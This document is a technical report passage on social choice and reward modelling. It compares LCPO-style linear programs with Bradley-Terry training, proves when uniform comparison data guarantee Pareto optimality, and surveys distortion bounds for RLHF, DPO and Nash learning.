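Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data that Google DeepMind collected for its Habermas Machine project on democratic deliberation. The dataset contains 2,710 small elections. In each, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on one topic. The main experiment used 500 questions, with four statements each, for a total of 2,000 statements. A pretrained text encoder turned each question and statement into a vector with 768 coordinates. The baseline was a linear Bradley-Terry reward on the same embeddings. All the error rates below use θ alone, without corrections.

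| Method | All required pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total correction | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 |
| Penalised version | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in total violations, but the drop from 17.51% to 1.39% is 16.12 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 92%. Both methods reversed few unanimous pairs. Four statements per question give at most 3,000 pairs, and the published rates imply that about a quarter were unanimous, so the penalised program reversed roughly three unanimous pairs and Bradley-Terry about seventeen.

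Nasipuri and colleagues counted these violations on the same pairs they had used for fitting, and reported no test on held-out questions. This matters because the model had a lot of freedom to fit the data. θ has 768 adjustable coordinates, while 500 questions supply at most 1,500 independent directions, because the difference vectors between four statements span at most three dimensions. When the researchers compressed the embeddings to 500 dimensions, the penalised program's total error rose from 1.39% to 13.31%, against 20.50% for Bradley-Terry. Much of the main result may therefore reflect the capacity to fit these particular rankings, and the experiment doesn't measure how well θ would rank statements on a new question.

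The compressed embeddings also reversed the result for unanimous pairs. With 500 questions, Bradley-Terry violated PO less often at every reduced size they tried:

| Dimensions | Unanimous pairs reversed, penalised program | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 250 | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 5.07% | 3.34% |

This is probably because Bradley-Terry training uses the vote counts. A unanimous pair contributes five labels in one direction, while the labels of a three-to-two pair largely cancel out. The penalised program does not give unanimous pairs this extra weight when it cannot satisfy every pair. It makes fewer total errors because it does better on the disputed pairs, where it is fitted to the majority's choice and Bradley-Terry training is not. In this comparison, Bradley-Terry training is better for a developer who cares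 mainly about PO and has a limited embedding, and the penalised program is better for one who wants to follow majorities.

The Bradley-Terry baseline was also at a disadvantage because its θ had to stay within the same limits of −1 and 1. These limits restrict the baseline far more than the program, because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as gaps widen, while the program requires a gap of only 0.00001. Such a limit can cause reversals by itself, as in the single-voter example above. The run time is even less informative, because Nasipuri and colleagues fitted the baseline with a general-purpose constrained optimiser, capped at 100 iterations. Fitting 768 parameters to a few thousand pairs is an ordinary logistic regression, which specialised software normally completes in seconds.

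### What makes these rules hard to deploy

Slowness is therefore a weak argument against combinatorial rules as a class. Five to twelve minutes for 2,000 statements is practical, though the two million programs LCPO needs in the worst case might not be. Nasipuri and colleagues compared the number of programs each method needs but did not run LCPO. The more serious difficulties concern the input the rules require and what they guarantee about new responses.

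The guarantee covers only the listed responses, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible responses as effectively unbounded. In the medicine example, LCPO ranks the three responses A, B, C, and θ = (1, −0.5) produces that ranking with scores of 2, 0 and −0.5. This θ satisfies both axioms on the list, although it penalises harmlessness. A new response D at (1.1, 3) would be slightly more helpful than B and considerably more harmless. All five voters would prefer D to B, but this θ gives D a score of −0.4 and B a score of 0. The vector (1, 0) gives the same ranking of A, B and C and scores D above B, but LCPO does not require a developer to choose it.

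The rules also need several labels for each pair. Ge and colleagues note that LCPO does not need complete rankings, only the majority winners and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from a sample of voters. Majorities are easier to estimate than unanimity. If 20% of a population disagrees with the rest about a pair, five randomly chosen people will all agree with the majority about a third of the time. LCPO would then treat the pair as unanimous and enforce it absolutely. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a separate vector to each voter's answers and inferring the missing rankings from it. This makes every ranking feasible by construction, but the rule then uses models of the voters, including any errors introduced by the fitting.

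Both methods also need a fixed embedding. Developers usually train the embedding along with the final layer, which makes the constraints nonlinear in the trained parameters, so a linear program cannot train both. A developer could solve the program again each time the embedding changes, but this would be far more awkward than adding a term to a loss.

LCPO determines an order, but reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the score gaps. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues describe, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Doubling θ leaves every ranking unchanged but squares these multipliers. A developer who uses LCPO therefore has to set the scale another way, and a gap that barely satisfies PO may have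 almost no effect on the trained model.

One family of voting methods avoids the need for a list by giving up the reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the language model to produce responses that do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons with those of its strongest opponent. In practice, the model is trained against versions of itself. For a fixed list of responses and no other constraints, the outcome is a maximal lottery, a classical voting rule that always picks a response that beats all the others, if one exists, and chooses at random among responses when majorities form a cycle. The method still needs a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and that model has to generalise from limited data too.

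### When to use them anyway

LCPO and the correction programs are the better choice when the list is short and final and the same voters can judge every pair. For example, a developer choosing among twenty drafts of a standard reply to a sensitive question only needs to rank those drafts. With five written principles as voters, labelling all 190 pairs takes 950 judgements, which a language model can easily supply. LCPO then guarantees that no draft ranks below one that is worse under every principle, provided the rankings meet its assumption. If they do not, the program with corrections gives the same guarantee, and the corrections do no harm because there will be no new drafts to score. If linearity serves no purpose, the ordinary Copeland rule is simpler and satisfies both axioms.

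LCPO and the correction programs also suit a developer who has decided that majorities should prevail. A developer who prefers a compromise between the camps has less reason to use them.

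## Which comparison distributions guarantee unanimity

A rule that searches a list of responses can satisfy PO on that list but violate it on a response outside the list, as LCPO can in the medicine example. Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary loss-based training and ask which comparison data would make its outcome respect unanimity for every possible response.

### Unanimity in every direction

A linear voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of their difference vector, so PO can be defined without a list of responses. Hollender and Kraiczy extend it to the whole embedding space. If every voter prefers a direction x, meaning that ⟨v_i, x⟩ > 0 for all i, then the reward must satisfy ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0. In the medicine example, the new response D differs from B by (0.1, 1). Both camps prefer this direction, but θ = (1, −0.5), which LCPO could return, gives it a score of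 −0.4. This θ violates the extended version even though it satisfies PO on the listed responses.

The extended version has a simple geometric form. Suppose there is at least one direction z that all voters prefer. Then θ satisfies PO in every direction exactly when

θ = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

If θ has this form and all voters prefer x, then ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive because it is a sum of positive numbers with non-negative weights, at least one of which is positive. For the converse, suppose θ does not have this form. If θ is zero, then ⟨θ, z⟩ = 0, which violates PO. Otherwise, by Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, there is a direction x with ⟨θ, x⟩ < 0 that no voter scores negatively. Some voters may be indifferent to x, but adding a small enough multiple of z makes them all prefer it while keeping its score under θ negative,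 which violates PO.

If no direction appeals to all voters, as when two voters have exactly opposite vectors, PO imposes no requirement.

PO therefore allows any compromise that gives no voter a negative weight. In the medicine example, this means any nonzero θ with no negative coordinates. The six-response counterexample, with voters (1, 1) and (−1, 0), violated this condition. Its fitted vector was about (0.26, 0.02), which equals 0.02 × (1, 1) − 0.24 × (−1, 0), so the minority's preferences counted against a response.

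A θ that copies one voter and ignores the rest also satisfies PO, so the axiom does not rule out a dictator. It can still be hard to satisfy exactly. With five principles and a 4,096-dimensional embedding, θ must lie in the span of the principles, which has at most five dimensions, and any component outside that span, however small, reverses some unanimous direction.

### The theorem for uniform data

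In Hollender and Kraiczy's idealised dataset, every direction is equally common and every difference vector has length one. Let ℓ(s) be the loss on a pair when the rejected response outscores the preferred one by s, so that ℓ(s) = log(1 + exp(s)) for Bradley-Terry. The total loss adds up ℓ(−⟨θ, x⟩) over all directions x that a voter prefers, and then over all voters. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that every θ that minimises this total satisfies PO in every direction, under these assumptions:

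- The voters and the reward are linear in the same fixed embedding, and the voters make no labelling errors.
- The loss ℓ is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley-Terry and exponential losses both qualify.
- At least two voters have different directions.
- Training reaches the exact minimum over a continuous distribution of comparisons, which no finite dataset can match exactly.

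The assumption about two voters ensures that a minimum exists. If all voters had the same direction, lengthening θ in that direction would always lower the Bradley-Terry loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy allow lengths to vary at random within a bounded range, as long as the lengths have the same distribution for every direction and every voter. The theorem still applies because averaging the loss over these lengths gives another function that meets the same conditions.

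Unlike LCPO, the theorem does not require anyone to identify the unanimous pairs. The total loss depends only on the share of voters who prefer each direction, so with unlimited data, each comparison needs a label from only one randomly chosen voter. Voters could also judge separate sets of pairs, as the helpfulness and harmlessness raters did for *Constitutional AI*, provided that each voter's set covers all directions uniformly.

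### Why training cannot stop at a violation

The proof starts from the symmetry of the data. Because the directions are uniform, rotating θ and a voter's vector together doesn't change that voter's loss, so the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between the two vectors.

For a fixed length of θ, a smaller angle between θ and a voter gives that voter a lower loss. On uniform data, the two disagree on a share of the directions equal to the angle between them divided by 180°, so a third at 60° and a sixth at 30°. Turning θ towards the voter leaves the distribution of gap sizes unchanged, but θ now scores the right response higher in some pairs where it used to score the wrong one higher. The voter's loss falls because ℓ is higher for a gap in the wrong direction than for an equal gap in the right one.

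Now suppose that θ violates PO, so that it gives a negative score to some direction x that all voters prefer. (If the score is exactly zero, a slight change in x makes it negative.) Hollender and Kraiczy construct a better vector,

θ′ = (1 + δ)θ + εx,

with δ and ε both positive. Adding x brings the vector into closer agreement with every voter, because every voter scores x positively. It also shortens the vector at first, because θ and x are more than 90° apart, and the factor 1 + δ makes up for this. Stretching θ hurts any voter who scores θ negatively, so Hollender and Kraiczy set ε to a multiple of δ large enough for the gain from x to exceed that harm for every voter. They then choose δ so that θ′ has the same length as θ. The new vector makes a smaller angle with every voter, so every voter's loss is lower, and θ cannot have been the minimum.

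The loss has a minimum because no θ can match two different voters on every comparison, and the penalty for its mistakes keeps growing as θ gets longer. The minimum is not at the zero vector, because a small step from zero in a direction that all voters prefer lowers every voter's loss.

The six-response counterexample illustrates this rotation. Measured anticlockwise from the first axis, the majority's vector lies at 45° and the minority's at 180°, while training on that dataset produced a θ at about 4°. Turning θ anticlockwise brings it closer to both vectors until it reaches 45°. On uniform data, each step of that turn would lower the loss for both groups. Turning θ further towards the minority's vector would keep lowering the minority's loss but raise the majority's.

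Because the rotation preserves the length of θ, the guarantee also holds with a cap on that length or a penalty on its square, a common precaution against overfitting. In the single-voter example above, fixing the length was enough to cause a reversal, but on uniform data the best vector of that length would point in exactly the same direction as the voter's own. For loss-based training, the guarantee would not necessarily hold with separate limits on each coordinate, like the range of −1 to 1 that Nasipuri and colleagues impose in their linear programs, because a rotation can push a coordinate past its limit.

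### The Bradley-Terry fit is the average voter

For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows exactly which compromise training selects. Let g = ⟨θ, x⟩ be the score gap on a direction x that the voter prefers. The identity given earlier states that a gap in the wrong direction costs g more than the same gap in the right direction. The loss on the pair is therefore

ℓ(−g) = ½[ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g)] − ½g.

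The part in brackets is the same for g and −g, so on uniform data its total depends only on the length of θ. The remaining part adds up ⟨θ, x⟩ over the directions the voter prefers. These fill the half of the sphere centred on the voter's vector, and their average points along that vector. If uᵢ is vᵢ rescaled to length one, then

total loss = (a term depending only on the length of θ) − c⟨θ, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ⟩,

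where c is a positive constant. Whatever the length of θ, the loss is lowest when θ points along u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The fitted reward thus follows the average voter, with every voter's vector rescaled to length one, and PO follows at once from the geometric form above. In the medicine example, θ points along (0.6, 0.4). For the voters of the six-response counterexample, with a 60% majority, θ would point at about 87° and not 4°.

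*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same average by studying how much a researcher can learn from asking each voter very few questions. It assumes that voters are linear, that their vectors have length one, and that the researcher can pose a comparison in any direction. One comparison per voter is then enough to identify the average voter vector, and the number of voters needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the dimension. This average determines which response has the highest mean utility across voters.

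However, Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per voter is not enough to determine how widely utilities vary between voters. Two comparisons per voter can identify the whole distribution of voter vectors. Developers can therefore use uniform data with one anonymous label per voter to learn a reward for the average voter, but to protect people poorly served by that average, they need to know which labels came from the same person. The assumption that any direction is available is also strong, because someone has to produce two readable responses whose embeddings differ in exactly that direction. Ge and colleagues leave this as an engineering problem.

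### Lengths that depend on direction

Uniformly spread directions do not guarantee unanimity when difference vectors are longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy added a counterexample with two embedding dimensions to the revised version of their paper. Its directions are uniformly spread, but each difference vector reaches from the origin to an ellipse that is taller than it is wide. The larger camp's vector points along (1, 1). The smaller camp's vector points almost exactly the opposite way, leaving a very thin wedge of directions that both camps prefer.

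The proof uses a slightly distorted circle and camps of nearly equal size. The effect is easier to see with an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide and camps of 60% and 40% whose vectors are 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) away from being exact opposites. PO requires θ to lie between 45° and roughly 224°. With a circle, the Bradley-Terry fit points at about 46°, just inside this range. With the ellipse, it points at about 39°. The two camps agree on about 0.3% of all comparisons, and the reward fitted with the ellipse gets all of those wrong.

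Longer vertical differences turn θ away from the vertical here, because lengthening a pair raises its resistance to changes in θ faster than it raises its pull. For this ellipse, the larger camp's vertical pull is about 1.6 times its horizontal pull, but the vertical resistance is twice the horizontal resistance. The fit therefore gives θ a smaller vertical coordinate.

A developer can remove this problem by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This doesn't change any linear voter's preferences. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder because it requires reweighting existing pairs or collecting new ones.

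### Majorities can still lose

The guarantee covers only PO. Hollender and Kraiczy extend PMC to the whole embedding space in the same way, requiring ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 for every direction x that a strict majority of voters prefers, whenever some θ can satisfy this. They prove that loss-based training can violate this requirement even on the idealised dataset, for any strictly convex loss that meets the theorem's other conditions.

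In the proof, a share p of the voters are at (0, 1) and the rest are at (1, 0). When p is exactly one half, swapping the two coordinates leaves the loss unchanged, so the best θ lies on the diagonal between the camps. If p falls slightly below one half, the best θ moves only slightly, but PMC requires θ to point exactly along (1, 0), because any other direction would overrule the majority on some comparison. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the average-voter formula gives a θ that points along (1 − p, p), which violates PMC whenever both camps have voters and one is larger, even when the vote is not close.

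This result contradicts the claim by Dong and colleagues that Hollender and Kraiczy enforce PMC by reweighting the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy's conference abstract may have contributed to the mistake. They wrote that with uniform coverage, broad classes of loss-based rules "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees", without naming the axioms or mentioning lengths. In the revised abstract, they claim only PO and specify equal lengths. Nasipuri and colleagues report the result correctly.

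The failure matters only if PMC is desirable. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is, because of the jump at a 50% share described earlier. But Nasipuri and colleagues treat agreement with the majority as an obvious requirement for any final ranking.

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, make a fuller case for compromise. They consider a website that ranks hotels by several criteria, with weights set by the user. The ordinary Kemeny rule returns the price ranking unchanged as soon as price has more than half the weight, so reviews and location have no effect. They think a criterion with 51% of the weight should have 51% of the influence. Their alternative squares the number of pairwise disagreements with each ranking before adding them up, which heavily penalizes large disagreements with any one ranking. With only two rankings, this rule divides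 the disputed pairs between them in proportion to their weights, up to rounding. In an example with six real hotels, the price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the combined ranking followed price on seven of these pairs and reviews on three.

Bradley-Terry training on uniform data also divides the disputed comparisons between two camps, but the split depends on the angle between the camps' vectors. The table follows from the average-voter formula and holds in any number of dimensions.

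| Angle between the camps' vectors | Disputed comparisons that go to a 60% camp |
|---|---|
| 30° | 60% |
| 90° | 63% |
| 135° | 69% |
| 170° | 89% |
| 179° | 99% |

When the two camps differ moderately, each camp's influence is close to proportional to its size. When they are almost opposed, their vectors mostly cancel in the average, and the remainder points almost in the larger camp's direction. Uniform data therefore do not guarantee proportional influence, and a minority that disagrees with the majority about almost everything has very little influence.

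Lederer and colleagues accept that following the majority is appropriate in elections and when noisy judges are trying to find a correct ranking. In reward modeling, annotators' disagreement about whether an answer contains a factual error is likewise largely noise, so the majority is a sensible guide. But when the voters are written principles, they disagree because the principles differ. PMC is a poor requirement for constitutional training because a rule that ignores every principle except the one with 51% of the weight defeats the purpose of writing several.

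PMC over all directions also requires nothing in many cases. Take three equally weighted principles, none of whose vectors is a combination of the other two. Then there are three directions that the principles score at (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1). A majority prefers each direction, so PMC would require θ to score all three positively, and hence their sum as well. But every principle scores the sum at −1, so PMC would also require θ to score it negatively. No θ can do both, so PMC imposes no requirement here. It matters mainly when one camp holds more than half the weight, which is also where the objection to it is strongest.

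### Other distributions with the same guarantee

Uniformity depends on the coordinates of the embedding. If a developer doubles one coordinate of every response, the model can still express the same linear rewards, but directions that were evenly spread no longer are. PO does not depend on the coordinates, so the uniform distribution in the original coordinates cannot be the only one that guarantees PO.

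Let T be any invertible matrix, and replace each embedding x with Tx. A voter with vector v has the vector w = (Tᵀ)⁻¹v in the new coordinates and makes the same choices, because ⟨w, Tx⟩ = ⟨v, x⟩. If the directions of the difference vectors are uniform in the new coordinates, and the developer rescales every difference vector to length one there, then the theorem applies. By the geometric form of PO, the fitted vector is then a combination λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ with no negative weights. Multiplying it by Tᵀ gives λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ in the original coordinates, so the reward satisfies PO there too.

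In the original coordinates, this dataset's difference vectors end on an ellipsoid, and their directions are concentrated near the long axes rather than uniform. The counterexample above violated unanimity because it combined elliptical lengths with uniform directions. Unanimity would have held if the directions had been concentrated near the vertical, as they are when one stretches a circle into that ellipse.

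The result also covers difference vectors that follow a multivariate normal distribution centred on zero. A change of coordinates makes this distribution perfectly round, with lengths that do not depend on direction. The lengths have no upper bound, but the Bradley-Terry loss grows slowly enough for the averaging argument to still work. Such a dataset therefore guarantees PO without reweighting, even if it varies much more in some directions than in others. Real difference vectors may be far from normal, for instance because of clusters or near-duplicates, but an uneven spread alone does not show that unanimity is at risk.

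Although all these distributions guarantee PO, they produce different rewards. In the new coordinates, Bradley-Terry training rescales each voter's vector w to length one before averaging, so changing the coordinates changes how much each voter counts. In the medicine example, suppose the developer halves, keeps or doubles the harmlessness coordinate and then makes the directions uniform and the lengths equal. Converted back to the original coordinates, the results are:

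| Harmlessness coordinate | Direction of θ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Unchanged | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Doubled | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

All three rewards put B above C, as every voter wants. They differ on which scores higher, the exact dose without warnings or the usual range with warnings, and this is the question that divides the voters. If the voters' vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), a suitable change of coordinates can produce any mixture of positive weights.

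When difference vectors are normally distributed, training in effect divides each voter's scores by their typical gap between paired responses, then averages the results, weighted by the voters' shares. If the pairs differ widely in harmlessness and only slightly in helpfulness, one unit of harmlessness counts for less in the fitted reward than one unit of helpfulness. A team that collects many pairs with extreme differences in harmlessness could therefore unintentionally reduce the weight of harmlessness.

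Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has a meaningful reference measure, a standard distribution for judging whether a dataset is balanced. PO cannot be used to identify one because it holds under every distribution described here. A developer has to choose a distribution on other grounds, such as how much each principle should count or which comparisons the reward model will make in use.

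## From worst-case axioms to sampled training data

The impossibility theorems show that there is some dataset on which training reverses a unanimous preference. A developer trains on one particular dataset, drawn from sources they partly control, and needs to know how likely a reversal is there. Hollender and Kraiczy say they turn to the data for this reason. Social choice theory usually seeks guarantees that hold on every instance, while a developer can choose which comparisons to sample.

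### Every dataset, or one source of data

As a voting axiom, PO is a claim about a way of fitting rewards:

*For every finite set of responses and every set of voters, the fitted reward ranks every unanimous pair correctly.*

A realistic claim about a training pipeline looks different:

*For this source of pairs and these voters, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of N pairs, the fitted reward reverses at most a share ε of the unanimous pairs in a chosen test distribution.*

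The sampled claim applies to a fixed source and a fixed set of voters. It can fail if the draw is unlucky, and it allows some reversals even if the draw is lucky. The uniform-data theorem lies between this claim and the worst-case one. It assumes infinitely many training pairs from a fixed distribution, but it covers every set of voters with at least two directions and every unanimous direction.

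A single counterexample refutes the axiom, however unlikely it is in practice. The six-response example requires c′ to lie very close to c, in a position that both camps prefer. The reversal persists if the responses move slightly, so a source that can produce any arrangement has a positive, though possibly negligible, probability of producing one with a reversal. A real dataset also pools pairs from thousands of prompts, and one θ has to fit them all. Even if the six responses appeared under one prompt, the pairs from the other prompts would largely determine θ.

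A developer learns equally little about the axiom from good results on sampled data. Suppose they test 3,000 fresh unanimous pairs and find no reversals. With 95% confidence, the reversal rate in that test distribution is below about 0.1%, but one reversed pair anywhere violates PO. The bound also covers only the voters and source of pairs tested, so it no longer applies if the developer adds a principle or moves to a new kind of prompt.

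Failure can still be common when training data are sampled at random. In the earlier example with elliptical lengths, even unlimited data produced a reward that violated PO. A larger random sample from that source brings the fitted reward closer to that one, which makes a violation more likely.

### What a finite sample keeps of the uniform-data guarantee

PO in every direction requires θ to be a weighted sum of the voters' vectors with no negative weights. When there are fewer voters than embedding dimensions, these sums form a set with no interior, like a flat sheet in a room. A θ learned from a random finite sample almost surely lies outside this set.

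To see why, suppose the fitted θ lay in the span of the voters' vectors. The scores and labels would then depend only on the part of each difference vector inside the span. With uniform directions, the part outside the span points in a random direction, independent of both. At the minimum of the loss, the gradients from all the pairs must cancel in every direction, including those outside the span, but randomly oriented gradients cancel exactly with probability zero.

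Exact PO can still hold when there are as many linearly independent voters as dimensions. In the medicine example, which has two dimensions and two camps, the ideal θ lies 34° from the nearest edge of the permitted region. A hundred uniform pairs typically give an error of about 9°, so the fitted reward would almost always satisfy PO.

In larger embeddings, a developer can at best limit the share of unanimous directions that the reward reverses. Hollender and Kraiczy leave sampling bounds as an open problem, so the figures that follow are this report's own rough large-sample estimate.

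Assume that each of N uniform pairs has length one and one label from a randomly chosen voter, and turn each difference vector to point towards the preferred response. Let R be the length of the average of the voters' unit vectors. Each difference vector then contributes about 0.8R/√d in the direction of the average voter, so together they contribute 0.8RN/√d. The rest of each vector is close to random, and N random unit vectors add up to a vector of length about √N. Dividing this noise by the signal gives

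angular error in radians ≈ (1.25/R) × √(d/N).

The error is therefore of order √(d/N), and disagreement between voters increases it by shrinking R. The Bradley-Terry fit does slightly better than this simple sum, because pairs that it already ranks confidently and correctly exert less pull. For two camps of 60% and 40% with perpendicular vectors, R is 0.72 and the multiplier comes to about 1.4. With d = 768, the size of the text embeddings in the deliberation experiment, the estimate gives:

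| Pairs | Angular error | All comparisons ranked differently from the ideal fit | Unanimous comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21° | 12% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 7° | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2° | 1% | 0.05% |

The first row is somewhat optimistic, because the approximation assumes far more pairs than dimensions.

Sampling error reverses few unanimous comparisons because the ideal θ gives both camps positive weight. A small error can reverse only pairs with a score gap near zero, and a unanimous pair has such a gap only if both camps are almost indifferent. Adding principles strengthens this effect. With five perpendicular principles of equal weight and 100,000 pairs, the angular error rises to about 13°, but the share of unanimous comparisons reversed falls to about 0.03%, because the error can reverse only those that are nearly tied under all five principles.

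Nearly opposed camps are much harder to serve. If all lengths in the two-camp ellipse example are made equal so that the theorem applies, then with d = 768 and 100,000 pairs, the angular error is about 28°. The reward reverses about 48% of the unanimous comparisons, which is only slightly better than chance. Reducing this to a quarter would take about 16 million pairs. Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem, because the camps agree on so few comparisons.

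These figures also assume independent pairs. When InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine responses, they produced 36 pairs whose difference vectors span at most eight dimensions, so these pairs carry less information than 36 separate draws. If the directions are not uniform, more data removes the sampling error but not any bias from the distribution.

A developer who can label pairs under each principle separately can instead fit a vector to each principle and combine the vectors with non-negative weights. The combined vector satisfies PO exactly for the fitted vectors. But the fitted vectors are also estimates, so the combined vector can still reverse some pairs on which all the true principles agree.

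### How much average utility a method can lose

Reversing the ranking of two responses that everyone finds nearly equal usually does little harm. It can matter if the embedding places two responses close together despite an important difference, such as instructions that are identical except that one gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg. A count of reversals can't distinguish these cases, and it ignores disputed pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in utility instead.

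Gölz and colleagues assume that each user gets a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 from each response x, and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter κ, which they write as β, sets how reliably users pick the response they value more. A policy is a language model's distribution over responses. The distortion of an alignment method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

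Some loss is unavoidable if each user supplies one comparison. Suppose κ = 4.6, so that a user choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 errs 1% of the time. About 19% of users get utility 1 from response a and 0 from any other. The remaining 81% get 0 from a and 0.1 from any other. The minority almost always votes for a, while the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not, so the votes on every pair of responses split evenly. No method can pick out a from such data, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other response is 0.08. Making the majority's preference even weaker raises the ratio of these averages to 2.34. For large κ, this ratio is about κ/2.

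Gölz and colleagues compare this lower limit with three methods: ordinary RLHF, Nash learning (described earlier), and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in their analysis it has the same distortion as RLHF. They also consider a limit on how far training may move the policy from a reference model, usually the model before RLHF.

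| Method | No limit on movement, responses drawn independently | Limited movement, responses drawn independently | Responses drawn jointly as pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ | Can be unbounded |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

Nash learning therefore achieves the best possible guarantee, which is 2.34 at κ = 4.6. The upper bound for unrestricted RLHF at the same κ is about 5.5. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and let each response have its own score, so none of this loss comes from the limits of a linear reward.

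The worst-case population can still be far from typical. In the older version of the problem, users always choose the response they value more, so their choices don't show how much more they value it. For this setting, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed the exact distortion of a family of randomized voting rules in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*. With few alternatives, the distortion was much lower than the general bounds suggested, and this changed which rules they would recommend. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) shows that when utilities are linear in a d-dimensional embedding, the best worst-case distortion of a randomized rule grows as √d, provided the rule can use the responses' positions in the embedding. This bound also doesn't depend on the number of responses, though √d is already about 28 for a 768-dimensional embedding.

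### Why the choice of pairs matters more for RLHF

RLHF can do badly when the preference data contain many comparisons with a response that the language model rarely produces. The following example adapts the construction of Gölz and colleagues to κ = 4.6:

| Users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response a has an average utility of 0.21 and b only 0.04, and a wins about 70% of direct comparisons with b. But suppose c appears in the data 200 times as often as a or b. The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Because a few people like b very much, it beats c in 4.9% of comparisons, while a beats c in 4.6%. Response b therefore gets the higher reward.

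This would not matter if training could move the policy freely, because c has the highest reward and the highest utility. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c, and the limit on movement keeps c rare. Training then mainly shifts the policy between a and b, and it favors b, which gives users about a fifth of the utility of a. Nash learning would use the 70% result directly. How often a pair occurs would affect the precision of the estimated preference on that pair, but not the quantity being estimated.

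Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the preference data and the reference model have the same distribution of responses. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this for RLHF with capped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. For a representative range of limits on how far the trained model can move from the reference model, the distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and in the reference model. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order κ, which is optimal up to a constant. Moderate mismatches are tolerable because B depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so a response a thousand times as common in the data as in the reference model's output raises B only to about 7. The exponential loss therefore comes from a mismatch that a developer can reduce, rather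 than from RLHF itself.

The unbounded case arises from how responses are paired, so matching the frequency of individual responses may not remove it. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. The leaderboard deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often, and with some pairing patterns the top-ranked model could be arbitrarily less useful on average than another model.

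These results also have finite-sample versions. When each user supplies one comparison, the number of users must be large relative to 1/q², where q is the probability of drawing the rarest response. If the rarest response makes up 1% of draws, that is well over 10,000 users, and if it makes up 0.1%, well over a million. A linear reward avoids this requirement because the scores of rare responses can be inferred from those of common ones.

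### Should a guarantee depend on which comparisons are frequent?

Hollender and Kraiczy ask when changing the comparison distribution is justified, and when the guarantee should reflect the distribution that matters in use. In the medicine example, suppose A and B appear equally often. With the same voters and opinions, Bradley-Terry training with free scores ranks A first if the vague response C appears less than half as often as A, and B first if C appears more often than that.

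One can defend this dependence. If the alternatives come from the current model, a response's Borda count measures improvement over what users would otherwise have received. Many directions in an embedding may not correspond to any pair of readable responses, so guarantees about those directions would not protect anyone. There is also a practical reason, since Oko and colleagues show that matching the data to the reference model gives nearly optimal average utility. Rebalancing towards uniform directions could create the mismatch that their bound penalizes. The two guarantees use different models of the reward, so nobody has yet quantified the tradeoff between them.

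One reason to rebalance the data is that an answer's frequency is often an accident of sampling. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model may phrase the same answer in many ways, and that the number of paraphrases in the data depends partly on how someone sampled and filtered them. If C appears in ten wordings, B gains on A merely because the dataset contains more opponents that B always beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses in crowded parts of the embedding space. Its guarantee against near-duplicates depends on the chosen embedding and distance measure, so it too requires a judgement about which responses count as similar.

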